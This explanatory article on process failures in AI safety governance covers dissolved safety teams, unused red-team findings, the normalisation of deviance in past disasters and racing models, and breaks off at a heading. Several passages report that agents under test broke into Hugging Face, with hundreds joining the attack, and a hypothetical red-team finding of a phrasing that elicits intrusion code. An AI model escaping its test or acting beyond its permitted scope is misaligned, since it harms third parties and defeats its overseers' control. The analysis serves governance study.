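# Process failures in AI safety governance: cut safety teams, ignored risks, unwatched drift and unused red-team findings

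## What is a process failure in AI safety governance?

AI safety governance is the people, rules and procedures that an AI company uses to look for dangers in its systems and decide what to do about them. A process failure occurs when a step in finding, reporting, deciding on or fixing a danger is skipped or has no effect. The term doesn't cover defects in the model itself. For example, a chatbot that will explain how to break into a bank's network has a defect. If a tester reported the defect in March and the company released the chatbot in April without anyone reading the report, the company also has a process failure, which would remain even after the chatbot was fixed.

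These companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and many publish their procedures in a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack and autonomous behaviour, but their thresholds and testing frequency differ, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for released models. Nine set conditions for halting a deployment and eight for halting development, while one, Cohere's, sets neither. Companies rewrite these frameworks often, so the counts hold only for December 2025. OpenAI was preparing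 another version of its framework by August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### From training to release

Suppose a developer builds a new model called Lark. From the first day of training through the first year of public use, the developer has to carry out several safety functions, which are tasks that must be done no matter which team does them.

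Alignment research, the work of getting a model to pursue what its developers intend and noticing when it does not, starts earliest. If researchers see Lark cheating on its training exercises, the head of the training run can stop it, or an executive above that person can. Stopping at this stage means losing weeks and a great deal of computing, but it does happen. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models that OpenAI meant to deploy, and a longer delay to its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's tighter safeguards to an incident in which its own agents, under test, broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and to early evidence that a coming model might reach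 the top cyber threshold in the company's framework.

The next step is dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures whether Lark could, say, help a novice make a known biological weapon. Evaluators rarely stop anything themselves; they report a result, and the framework sets the consequence. Under the OpenAI rules that METR quotes, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model with "Critical" capability needs them while it is still in development. If a weak test fails to draw out what Lark can do, nobody learns that it has crossed one of these thresholds. Only seven of the twelve frameworks contained a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities.

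A red team is a group of people or programs that attack or provoke a system to find its faults before others do. Evaluators measure how capable Lark is, while the red team looks for ways around its safeguards. Each fault the red team records is a finding. At Lark's developer, the red team can file a finding and rate its severity, but it cannot delay the launch. This arrangement may well be common. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that red-team findings can be recorded without having any power to change the outcome.

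All of this material goes to release review, where somebody decides whether to release Lark. Decision rights, the written rules on who may pause, stop or restart an activity, matter most here, and they vary between companies. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders examines the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. NVIDIA says that its separate risk teams have authority to intervene in development timelines and launch decisions (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI development with industrial disasters, lists a safety review without a veto among the signs that growth and schedule have overridden other concerns.

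Once Lark is public, the next step is monitoring, which means continuously or repeatedly checking what the system does and what people do with it. Monitoring is only useful with escalation, which means passing a warning to someone with the authority to act. The engineer on call can block an account or switch off one of Lark's tools, but only an executive can withdraw the whole model. Incident response covers the hours and weeks after something goes wrong, when staff contain the harm, look for the cause, tell the people affected and decide when to restart.

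Outsiders can also stop a model at this late stage. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Because the company could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone. Global access returned on July 1. Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company frameworks. In the frameworks, developers promise to delay or withhold development or deployment, but these promises fall short of a plan for halting a system already in use.

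### Three tests

An event counts as a process failure if it meets three conditions. First, a warning existed, or a reasonable check would have produced one. Second, someone had, or should have had, the authority to act on it. Third, a feasible action would have lowered the risk.

Each has some give in it, the remedy test most of all. Never releasing Lark would always lower the risk, so "feasible" has to mean something like "worth its cost". American negligence law has a rough standard for this, which Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, set out. In Judge Learned Hand's formula of 1947, a defendant is liable for leaving out a precaution if

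$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the injury and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a four-day delay to repair Lark costs $2 million, and the repair cuts the chance of a $100 million intrusion from 5 percent to 1 percent. The delay saves an expected $4 million and the company should accept it. Nobody has trustworthy probabilities of this kind for AI models, so in practice the formula forces people to state their assumptions more than it settles the dispute.

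Unlike negligence, a process failure does not require damage. A plaintiff claiming negligence must prove a duty of care, a breach of it, and damage that the breach caused. A company can operate for years with what safety engineers call a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to an accident but has not yet done so. Kroll and colleagues draw on this distinction between hazards and accidents.

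Three versions of Lark's history show the tests at work.

In one case, outside specialists spend three weeks attacking Lark, the developer fixes the flaws they find, and a monitor runs from the first day. Two months later, a gang combines Lark with hacking software that did not exist at the time of the tests and breaks into a hospital's billing system. The monitor detects the gang within the hour and the engineer on call cuts it off, but the hospital has already lost its records. The process was sound despite the bad outcome, because there was no earlier warning and no reasonable check would have produced one.

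In a different version of the story, a red-teamer reports that one odd phrasing gets Lark to write working intrusion code. The release manager could delay the launch for the four days a repair would take, but never opens the report. The developer releases Lark, nobody outside discovers the phrasing, and a routine retraining fixes the flaw in the autumn. By the three tests this is still a process failure, even though luck prevented any harm and no inquiry follows. Managers who skip a step without consequences may also come to see it as unnecessary, which sociologists call the normalisation of deviance.

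In the last version, the manager opens the report and forwards it to the product team, which assumes that the safety team is handling it. Nobody sets a deadline. In week six, the monitor raises alerts on the same phrasing, but they go to the inbox of an engineer who has left the company. In week eight, the gang uses the phrasing on the hospital. The company failed at launch and again in week six, when it had newer evidence.

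If the manager had read the report, judged the risk small, and signed a note with the reasons, that would have been risk acceptance, a recorded decision by a named person to proceed despite a known risk. The decision might still have been poor, but a colleague could have found and disputed it. Even an organisation that completes every safety step it has set itself can drift toward a catastrophe, as Barkett and colleagues argue from the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters.

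Perez had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that in 972 the system was not stopped in any way. In 340 of those, someone had a means of stopping the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a means of stopping it was possible but nobody had put one in place. Of these, 506 lacked a legal or institutional authority, and 126 lacked the technology. For agentic systems, which act over many steps with little supervision, technology was the more common gap, missing in 30 of 35 cases. These figures don't measure how often AI developers fail, because deepfakes, misinformation and similar harms dominate the collection. Perez also concedes that in borderline cases it is hard to tell whether a means of stopping the system was unused or absent.

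### How one failure leads to another

Cut safety teams, ignored risks, unwatched drift and unused red-team findings differ in how far a warning gets. When a company cuts a team and gives its work to no one else, there may be no warning, because no one runs the checks. Model drift, a change over time in how well or how safely a deployed system behaves, goes unwatched when the logs contain signs of it but no one compares this month with last. A red-team finding goes unused when a tester writes down the warning but it doesn't reach anyone who must act on it. A company ignores a known risk when the warning reaches the person with authority to act and that person does nothing.

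One process failure can cause another. Say that Lark's developer has twenty people reviewing about 1,000 alerts a day, or fifty each. The company cuts the team to eight, so each reviewer now has 125 and begins to skim. Later, someone raises the monitor's threshold so that it flags half as many conversations. The monthly comparison with older versions of Lark stops because nobody outside the team had asked for it. Red-team reports still arrive, but the person who used to press engineers for fixes has left, and nobody is responsible for acting on the findings. The executives see fewer alerts and fewer escalations, so the model looks safer to them.

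The sequence can also run in reverse, with ignored findings leading to the loss of safety staff. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who publicly left AI companies, complaining that products came first. Researchers whose findings are ignored have a reason to leave, and their departure further weakens the checks. A cut does not prove a failure on its own, since a company may dissolve a team and move all its functions elsewhere. The question then is whether the work still gets done.

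### Why the warning looks clearer afterwards

Suppose Lark's monitor reads a million conversations a day, of which ten are dangerous. It catches nine of them, but it also flags one in every thousand harmless conversations, which makes about 1,000 false alarms. A reviewer who opens an alert has less than a one-in-a-hundred chance of looking at a real attack. After the break-in, an investigator starts from the gang's account and reads an alert that plainly describes the crime, without seeing the other thousand alerts from that day.

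Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how likely it was beforehand and how well others could have foreseen it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff writes in *Hindsight bias* that his doctoral research on it was partly inspired by a study of Pearl Harbor, where critics blamed commanders for missing signals that had been hard to distinguish from noise before the attack.

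Kamin and Rachlinski tested how hindsight bias affects judgments of fault. They asked 76 Stanford students about a city that could pay $100,000 a year for a winter bridge operator to prevent a flood that would cost $1 million. Hiring the operator was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10 percent. Of the 25 students who considered the decision as a planning committee before any flood, six (24 percent) would have hired the operator. The other 51 heard almost the same evidence as mock jurors in a lawsuit after a flood, and 29 of them (57 percent) held the city liable for not hiring one. The judge warned about half of these jurors about hindsight and told them to think of other ways events could have gone. The warning made no detectable difference, as 56 percent of the jurors who heard it found the city liable, compared with 58 percent of those who didn't.

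This was a small experiment on students who judged alone, and people may be readier to assign blame in a trial than in a planning meeting. Other evidence mostly supports hindsight bias, though not all of it does. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that identified over 800 articles on the bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, which tracks attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 experiment, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The bias probably exists and varies in size with the setting. A related bias, outcome bias, adds to it. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* explains that people tend to assume that whoever caused an accident must have been careless.

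Organisations can also use hindsight bias as an excuse. Kroll and colleagues argue that the dangers were well known before disasters such as Chernobyl and *Challenger*, and that organisations did not act on them. That judgment is also made in hindsight, so it needs evidence from before the event. Such evidence sometimes exists, as it does for Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed its weakness to rising interest rates, and responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model, which shows that staff had noticed the warning. About two and a half years later, losses on bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank.

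Applying the warning test fairly therefore means looking for dated documents: the report, the names of those who received it, and whatever else was in their queue that week. Even so, the documented cases are a skewed sample because, as Barkett and colleagues admit, the full record of such a failure exists only after the failure has happened. These cases can show how a process breaks but not how often.

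### Which evidence deserves more trust

Evidence about what went on inside a company varies a great deal in quality. From strongest to weakest, the usual order is this:

1. An independent investigation, by people who can see the company's records and publish what they find. Barkett and colleagues hold up the US National Transportation Safety Board as the model, since it answers neither to the aviation regulator nor to the industry.
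2. A court finding after a trial in which both sides tested the evidence. These are scarce, because most suits settle, and a finding that a danger was foreseeable deserves more caution than a finding about who sent which email.
3. A company's own post-mortem. Its writers have the best access of anyone and the strongest motive to leave things out, so an admission that hurts the company carries more weight than a reassurance.
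4. A press report from unnamed sources. The reporter may know how good the sources are, and the reader cannot. Leaked documents, or a second outlet with sources of its own, improve matters.
5. A pleaded allegation, which is a claim in a lawsuit that nobody has yet tested. If the complaint quotes an internal document, the quotation is worth more than the argument around it.

Timing matters as well as rank. The first public account of the Hugging Face intrusion, in July 2026, described a single AI system that strayed while pursuing its test objective. Five weeks later, as Perez notes, a technical report by OpenAI and an investigation by METR and Redwood Research replaced that account with one involving some 1,200 agents, about 700 of which had joined the attack.

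## Why do organisations override warnings they already have?

One explanation is that people stop taking a warning seriously after living with it for years without anything terrible happening. A competing explanation is that they understand the warning but decide that acting on it would mean giving up too much. The difference matters because the threat of a fine may move a manager who is weighing that trade-off, but it won't move one who sincerely believes the system is safe.

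### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The space shuttle *Challenger* launched at 36°F on January 28, 1986, and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch in the cold. They were worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that keep hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints. Based on earlier flights, they wanted a minimum launch temperature of 53°F. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA.

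In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) recalls abandoning her hypothesis that the Challenger launch was an example of misconduct and starting again. The launch had at first looked like a calculated decision to protect revenue, and she had chosen it for that sort of reason. Congress had underfunded the shuttle, so the programme depended on fees from satellite companies, and more flights meant more fees. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined three of the decisions that the presidential commission had listed as rule violations and found that they had followed NASA's rules.

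Vaughan's explanation was the normalisation of deviance. Her 1998 article *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* reconstructs how it worked without anyone having to hide anything or break a rule. The engineers had predicted no abnormal behaviour in the boosters. When a shuttle came back with a damaged booster, they first treated the damage as a heightened risk. Then they looked for the cause, found something peculiar to that flight, fixed it, ran tests and reclassified the damage as an acceptable risk. Most flights came back without damage, so the incidents seemed unconnected. When worse damage turned up, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of their original expectation of none.

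Vaughan's verdict on the Challenger launch is "mistake, not misconduct", though others are possible. Two NASA engineers urged a redesign of the booster joint in 1977, four years before the first shuttle flight, and NASA rejected their judgment, according to an account of the commission's findings from AIP, the American Institute of Physics. But by Vaughan's account, all but one of the contractor's engineers left the meeting on the night before the launch expecting more damage to the boosters, not a catastrophe. The one who feared a catastrophe had kept quiet out of respect for NASA's customs about who could speak. Since most of those who opposed the launch didn't expect anyone to die, it is hard to call it a knowing gamble with seven lives.

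### Four mechanisms in three disasters

Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from Vaughan's work and later research on organisational failure, and trace them through the *Challenger* disaster, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

Production pressure is the incentive to treat safety work as an obstacle. Over time it reverses the burden of proof, so that engineers who once had to show that a launch was safe now have to show that it is dangerous. On the eve of the *Challenger* launch, the pressure worked partly by rushing the engineers who objected. Vaughan describes how Thiokol's engineers set their own deadline because expensive launch preparations would begin at midnight. They divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together. NASA's managers found errors that contradicted the engineers'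 argument, which made the case for waiting look weak.

Boeing was under pressure from Airbus, which had announced the A320neo. Modifying the old 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and it spared airlines costly simulator training for their pilots. The modified plane's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Barkett and colleagues describe MCAS as initially a minor system for rare situations. Boeing then expanded its authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and each change was assessed as acceptable. In both crashes the sensor data were faulty, and the pilots could not override the software in time.

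False assurance from past success means taking the absence of disaster as proof of safety. NASA's engineers patched the O-ring problem with heat-resistant putty, the shuttles kept returning, and the agency came to regard the risk as acceptable. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing made a similar argument to its regulators, pointing to the successful performance of MCAS in a military tanker, although the version in the 737 MAX differed in ways that nobody explained to pilots.

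Three Mile Island is Barkett and colleagues' main example of structural secrecy, in which the ordinary division of labour keeps safety information from the people who need it. The accident began when a relief valve stuck open. The operators saw contradictory readings and could not work out what was happening inside the reactor. For years they had handled small anomalies informally, without reporting or analysing them, because treating each one as a crisis would have been unworkable. Practice at the plant had drifted far from the written procedures, and the people with the authority to change either never got the information.

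NASA had designed its reviews to prevent this, but they failed. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior reviewers relied on what each engineering group told them. The last meeting was a teleconference of 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida, with no video. Thiokol's side left the call to confer, and its managers came back recommending launch. People at the other two sites did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at those sites had been expecting the launch to be stopped.

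The last mechanism is that oversight becomes less independent as regulators and the industries they regulate grow comfortable with each other. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety analysis it was supposed to oversee. Some FAA engineers voiced doubts about the certification process, and their managers overrode them, according to a congressional inquiry that Barkett and colleagues cite.

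Not all of this evidence points to normalisation. Three Mile Island is better known as an example of the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex, tightly linked systems will sometimes fail regardless of their operators' habits, though Barkett and colleagues consider the two explanations compatible. The 737 MAX fits the rival explanation, that organisations knowingly accept risks to save money, at least as well as it fits normalisation. Boeing avoided simulator training because it cost money, and Barkett and colleagues themselves write that the company's engineers knew the risks.

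### Do AI companies fit the pattern?

Barkett and colleagues find all four mechanisms in the AI industry. Production pressure comes from competition among a few companies and from the rivalry between the United States and China. False assurance comes from benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and from releases that pass without incident, each of which makes a stricter standard harder to argue for next time. Structural secrecy arises because safety researchers, product teams and executives work under different incentives and see different information. On oversight, the companies write, run and enforce the evaluations meant to restrain them, and the expertise needed to check their work accumulates inside the same companies.

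They also argue that AI developers are in a worse position than their predecessors, because mechanisms that "appeared singly in the historical cases" now appear together. Their own account doesn't support this, since it describes both production pressure and false assurance in *Challenger*, and Vaughan adds structural secrecy.

The paper offers rather little evidence and acknowledges this, calling its contribution conceptual and stating that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have resigned in public and companies have rewritten their frameworks, but a company that was learning and adapting might produce the same record. The paper also cites the Hugging Face intrusion, but mainly to show that a model under test can escape its containment, which is a separate issue from how its developer treated warnings.

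Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell drift from learning. Researchers could compare the dates of successive versions of each company's safety framework with the dates of competitors' moves and new safety findings. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow the findings and sharpen or tighten its thresholds, whereas drift should produce revisions that follow competitors' moves and grow more permissive. Barkett and colleagues leave this comparison for future work, so the mapping is a plausible hypothesis that nobody has properly tested.

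### When ignoring a warning pays

Suppose a precaution costs $5 million and removes a 2 percent chance of a $500 million loss. It averts an expected loss of $10 million, so by Learned Hand's formula it is worth taking. But suppose the company would bear only 30 percent of the loss, because the rest would fall on customers and bystanders who cannot recover it. The company's own expected saving is then $3 million, and it skips the precaution. If *f* is the share of the loss that the company bears, it acts only when

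$$B < f \times P \times L$$

which in this case means that *f* must be above one half. Nobody here has misread anything. A red team could describe the danger perfectly, and the answer would be the same.

In a famous document of this kind, Ford executives compared the cost of fixing a design flaw in the Pinto, a small car, with the cost of the deaths they expected if they left it alone, valuing each life at $200,000. The fix was far more expensive, and Ford went ahead with production. Yet the leading researcher on the case told Vaughan that the executives may have regarded this as "simply good business" by the standards of their industry. If so, the calculation had become normal, and the two explanations overlap.

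It is unclear how often organisations calculate the costs and benefits of overriding a warning. Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. The proportion may be higher among companies, because they have shareholders. The review may also have missed some cases, since people who weigh lives against money have good reason not to write it down.

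Competition can push a developer to cut safety even when it would suffer the disaster in full. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, so *e* measures enmity. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises its chance of winning by 1/*µ* per unit cut, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds risk in the 1/*n* of cases that the team would have won anyway. Setting gain equal to cost gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and the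 chance of disaster is

$$1 - \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams run a 50 percent chance of disaster and five teams run 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams brings the risk down to zero. The surprising result concerns information. If the two fully hostile teams learn each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead. More teams usually make matters worse as well, although there are exceptions when each team knows only its own capability.

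Barkett and colleagues cite this model as one piece of evidence that AI companies have already reversed the burden of proof. The model can't establish this, because it shows only what rational teams would do under certain assumptions and contains no observations of any company.

### What 24 safe flights prove

*Challenger* was on the shuttle programme's 25th mission, so NASA had 24 flights without a loss behind it. Suppose that every flight carries the same independent chance *p* of destroying the shuttle. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)²⁴. The largest *p* that would still produce such a run 5 percent of the time is

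$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/24} \approx 0.117$$

At 95 percent confidence, 24 successes rule out only a loss rate above about 12 percent, and no airline could operate with a loss rate that high.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The flight record could hardly show which estimate was right, because a shuttle with the engineers' risk would survive 24 flights about 79 percent of the time, and one with the managers' risk would nearly always survive. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' figure with 95 percent confidence. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* quotes Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, where surviving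 the first shot is little comfort for the next.

Data from the same flights provided much better evidence than the number of safe returns. After the disaster, two of the commission's investigators, neither an engineer, charted booster damage against temperature for all the launches and found that damage was associated with cold. The engineers had the numbers but never made this chart, which Vaughan believes would have stopped the launch.

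For AI models, even a bound of 12 percent is too optimistic, because it assumes that every trial is alike. If the risk had grown by a tenth from each flight to the next, the same 24 successes would have been compatible with a risk of about 30 percent on the 25th. Successive AI models can also differ in what they are able to do. If an older model caused no break-ins only because it couldn't write working intrusion code, its record is no evidence about a successor that can. The risk may also fall as safeguards improve, and you can't tell from a count of past releases whether it is rising or falling.

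AI failures are also harder to count, because a developer may never learn that someone misused its chatbot, whereas everyone knows when a shuttle is lost. Kroll and colleagues call this an "epistemic blindness" in all studies of risk reduction, meaning that a problem that occurs proves a failure but the absence of one proves nothing. That is a little too strong for common faults, since a chatbot answers millions of questions and a fault that affected one answer in a thousand would show up quickly if anyone looked. The claim does hold for a rare disaster that depends on one skilled attacker.

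### Where the analogy is weak

Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, a criterion that favours disasters. For wider support, they cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review supports their argument less than it seems to, because if production pressure is everywhere and disasters are rare, pressure alone can't predict a disaster.

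A fairer test would compare organisations that faced similar pressure but had different results. The US Navy's submarine fleet allows something close to this comparison. According to Kroll and colleagues, the Navy has lost only one submarine covered by SUBSAFE, a quality programme for hulls, in an accident since the programme began. It was the USS *Scorpion*, which the Navy had hurried back to sea after cutting safety-critical work from its overhaul. One submarine is weak evidence, but the rest of the fleet also served under Cold War pressure.

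AI companies are also young, so they may lack established norms to deviate from. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that practices that would look deviant in a mature industry become the standard in a new one. That may be true, but it differs from what happened at NASA, which lost a norm it once had. The shuttle does resemble AI in that its design was unprecedented. Vaughan reports that its engineers therefore expected technical problems, which made each anomaly easier to accept.

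Perhaps the most important difference is that a developer can withdraw software. NASA could not call *Challenger* back after launch, while an AI company can restore last week's model within hours. It may therefore be sensible to release a system with small known faults and repair them later. But MCAS was also software, and the 737 MAX kept flying between its first crash in October 2018 and its second in March 2019. A rollback only helps if somebody recognises the first failure for what it is, and it can't return stolen data or recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are already on other people's computers.

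Finally, AI developers talk about these risks far more than NASA or Boeing did, and several have large safety teams. OpenAI's pause in training in August 2026 shows that a developer can act on a warning even at some disadvantage to itself. But awareness hasn't always prevented a repeat failure. Vaughan published her book on *Challenger* in 1996, and in 2003 NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) applies Vaughan's diagnosis of the O-ring failure to the foam strikes. This isn't independent confirmation, since Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter of the *Columbia* investigators' report. But at a lunch after the report came out, a woman in tears told her, "I can't believe we did this again," according to Columbia Magazine.

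### Which remedy follows

If companies override warnings because of a financial calculation, the remedy is to change their financial incentives. In the example above, a fine of more than $100 million after a disaster would make the precaution worth buying. A penalty of just over $2 million for skipping it would also work if an inspector was certain to notice. The racing model suggests different measures, such as merging projects, building trust between rivals and favouring technical approaches in which cutting corners gains little.

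Penalties deter people much less once deviance has become normal, because people who think they are following the rules don't expect to be punished. Vaughan accepts that punishment can be just, but objects that the next person in the job will face the same pressures, and that a fine can add to them by leaving the organisation with less money. She would rather have regulators on site often, since an outsider may notice what insiders take for granted, and have executives required to match their goals to their resources. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to report outside the chain of command that is trying to launch, and to have the power to halt a launch without being overridden by those managers. They would also require a written answer to every safety objection and fresh evidence of safety for every new model.

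A more popular remedy is a better safety culture, though Kroll and colleagues make limited claims for it. Such a culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, and can lead people to treat small irregularities as information about the system. Team training can help them share an accurate picture of the system's condition. But managers cannot simply install a culture. Appointing an official critic, for instance, has limited effect when colleagues regard the dissent as a formality, and a critic without independence, information, protection or influence gives only the appearance of scrutiny. Whether the junior pilot's objection holds depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

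Kroll and colleagues find a working example of such a decision in the teams that keep large websites running. These teams and their executives agree on an error budget, a fixed amount of failure allowed for a service. A target of 99.9 percent availability, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. Once a service has used up its budget, new features must wait. Executives can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written post-mortem. The rule helps against drift because the limit stays fixed, and against calculation because executives agreed to it before they had a particular launch to defend.

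It works, however, because downtime hurts the company that owns the website. Kroll and colleagues conclude that when safety conflicts with a company's long-term interests as well as its short-term ones, the commitment has to come from outside, for example through regulation. The company that bears 30 percent of the loss has no financial reason to impose such a rule on itself.

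## What happens when a company cuts or dissolves its safety team?

An error budget only works if somebody tracks it and can tell an executive when it has run out. At AI developers, a safety team usually does this kind of work. Since 2022, Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have each cut or broken up such a team, usually saying that the work would continue elsewhere in the company. That may well be true, but outsiders can rarely check it.

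### Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

Twitter's machine-learning ethics team looked for unfairness in the company's algorithms. In 2021 it confirmed that Twitter's photo-cropping software favoured white faces over Black ones, and the company largely stopped using it. In November 2022, a week after buying Twitter, Elon Musk laid off about half its employees, including nearly all of the ethics team, which had fewer than twenty members. He said Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. The company did not announce who would take over the team's work. Musk cut so much else at the same time that his view of this team is hard to infer.

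Microsoft's ethics and society team helped designers foresee the harm a new AI feature might do. It had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left it with seven, and a corporate vice-president told them that top executives wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands very quickly. He also said their work was moving into the product groups rather than going away. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the remaining seven during a cut of 10,000 jobs. This account comes from former employees and a leaked recording. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules, and said it had added people there and in product teams over the years. Former team members answered that designers often couldn't see how the rules applied to their products, and that explaining this had been the team's job.

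Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members joined the group that builds generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said it wanted them closer to product development. It didn't publish the size of the team, which earlier layoffs had reduced.

### Superalignment and its computing power

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The team's leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into broader research (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over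 AI safety*).

The Decoder reports that the team's work passed to John Schulman, another co-founder, as part of OpenAI's general safety research. He left for Anthropic three months later. Morris (2024) notes that OpenAI also announced a new safety committee less than ten days after dissolving the team. The committee's job was to advise the board, so it couldn't replace a group of researchers.

Commentators disagreed about why OpenAI dissolved the team. Lawfare published the harshest reading, that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The Decoder suggested that people might have expected very powerful AI too soon, but noted that Schulman expected such systems within two or three years. The reason may also have been more mundane. Both leaders had quit at once, and OpenAI may have had no one ready to run the team in its old form.

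The team's computing power is better evidence of its standing than these guesses. OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. When Leike resigned, he said his team had sometimes struggled to get enough. *The New Yorker* reported in 2026 that the team had received between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute, according to people who had worked on the team or closely with it.

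Growth could explain part of the gap, because 20 percent of OpenAI's old capacity would be a smaller share of a larger total. For that share to fall to 2 percent, though, capacity would have had to grow tenfold, and the team lasted only ten months. Timing could explain the rest. The pledge ran until 2027 with no yearly minimum, so OpenAI could have planned to deliver most of the compute at the end. The company may therefore have technically kept its promise while the team existed, even though researchers couldn't run their experiments. This suggests that a pledge of this kind needs a yearly amount that someone can check.

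### OpenAI's later reorganisations

In October 2024 Miles Brundage resigned as OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines roughly as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. His AGI Readiness team had advised on how well OpenAI and the rest of the world were preparing for AGI. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its economists under the chief economist and the others to existing teams, without publishing a headcount. Brundage said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish. He also wrote that no frontier developer was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

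Safety staff were also leaving without any reorganisation. In August 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 of the company's roughly 30 AGI safety researchers remained (Fortune, 2024).

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team was smaller, with seven employees. Sam Altman, the chief executive, put Joshua Achiam in charge of it in September 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that by February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team, moved its staff to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". OpenAI called the change routine and confirmed the new assignments to TechCrunch. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, Ropek (2026) quotes the company describing the team's work as keeping AI safe and trustworthy. But Platformer describes a team that promoted the company's mission, and neither account mentions any testing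 or monitoring, so closing the team may not have removed a safety function.

The merger of July 2026 affected far more people. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) reports these details from Wired and counts the merger as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead.

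OpenAI also breaks up teams that don't work on safety. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that the company split its robotics staff between research and product groups in November 2026, having wound down an earlier robotics effort in 2020. A company that reorganises this often will dissolve some safety teams even if it isn't targeting them.

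### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

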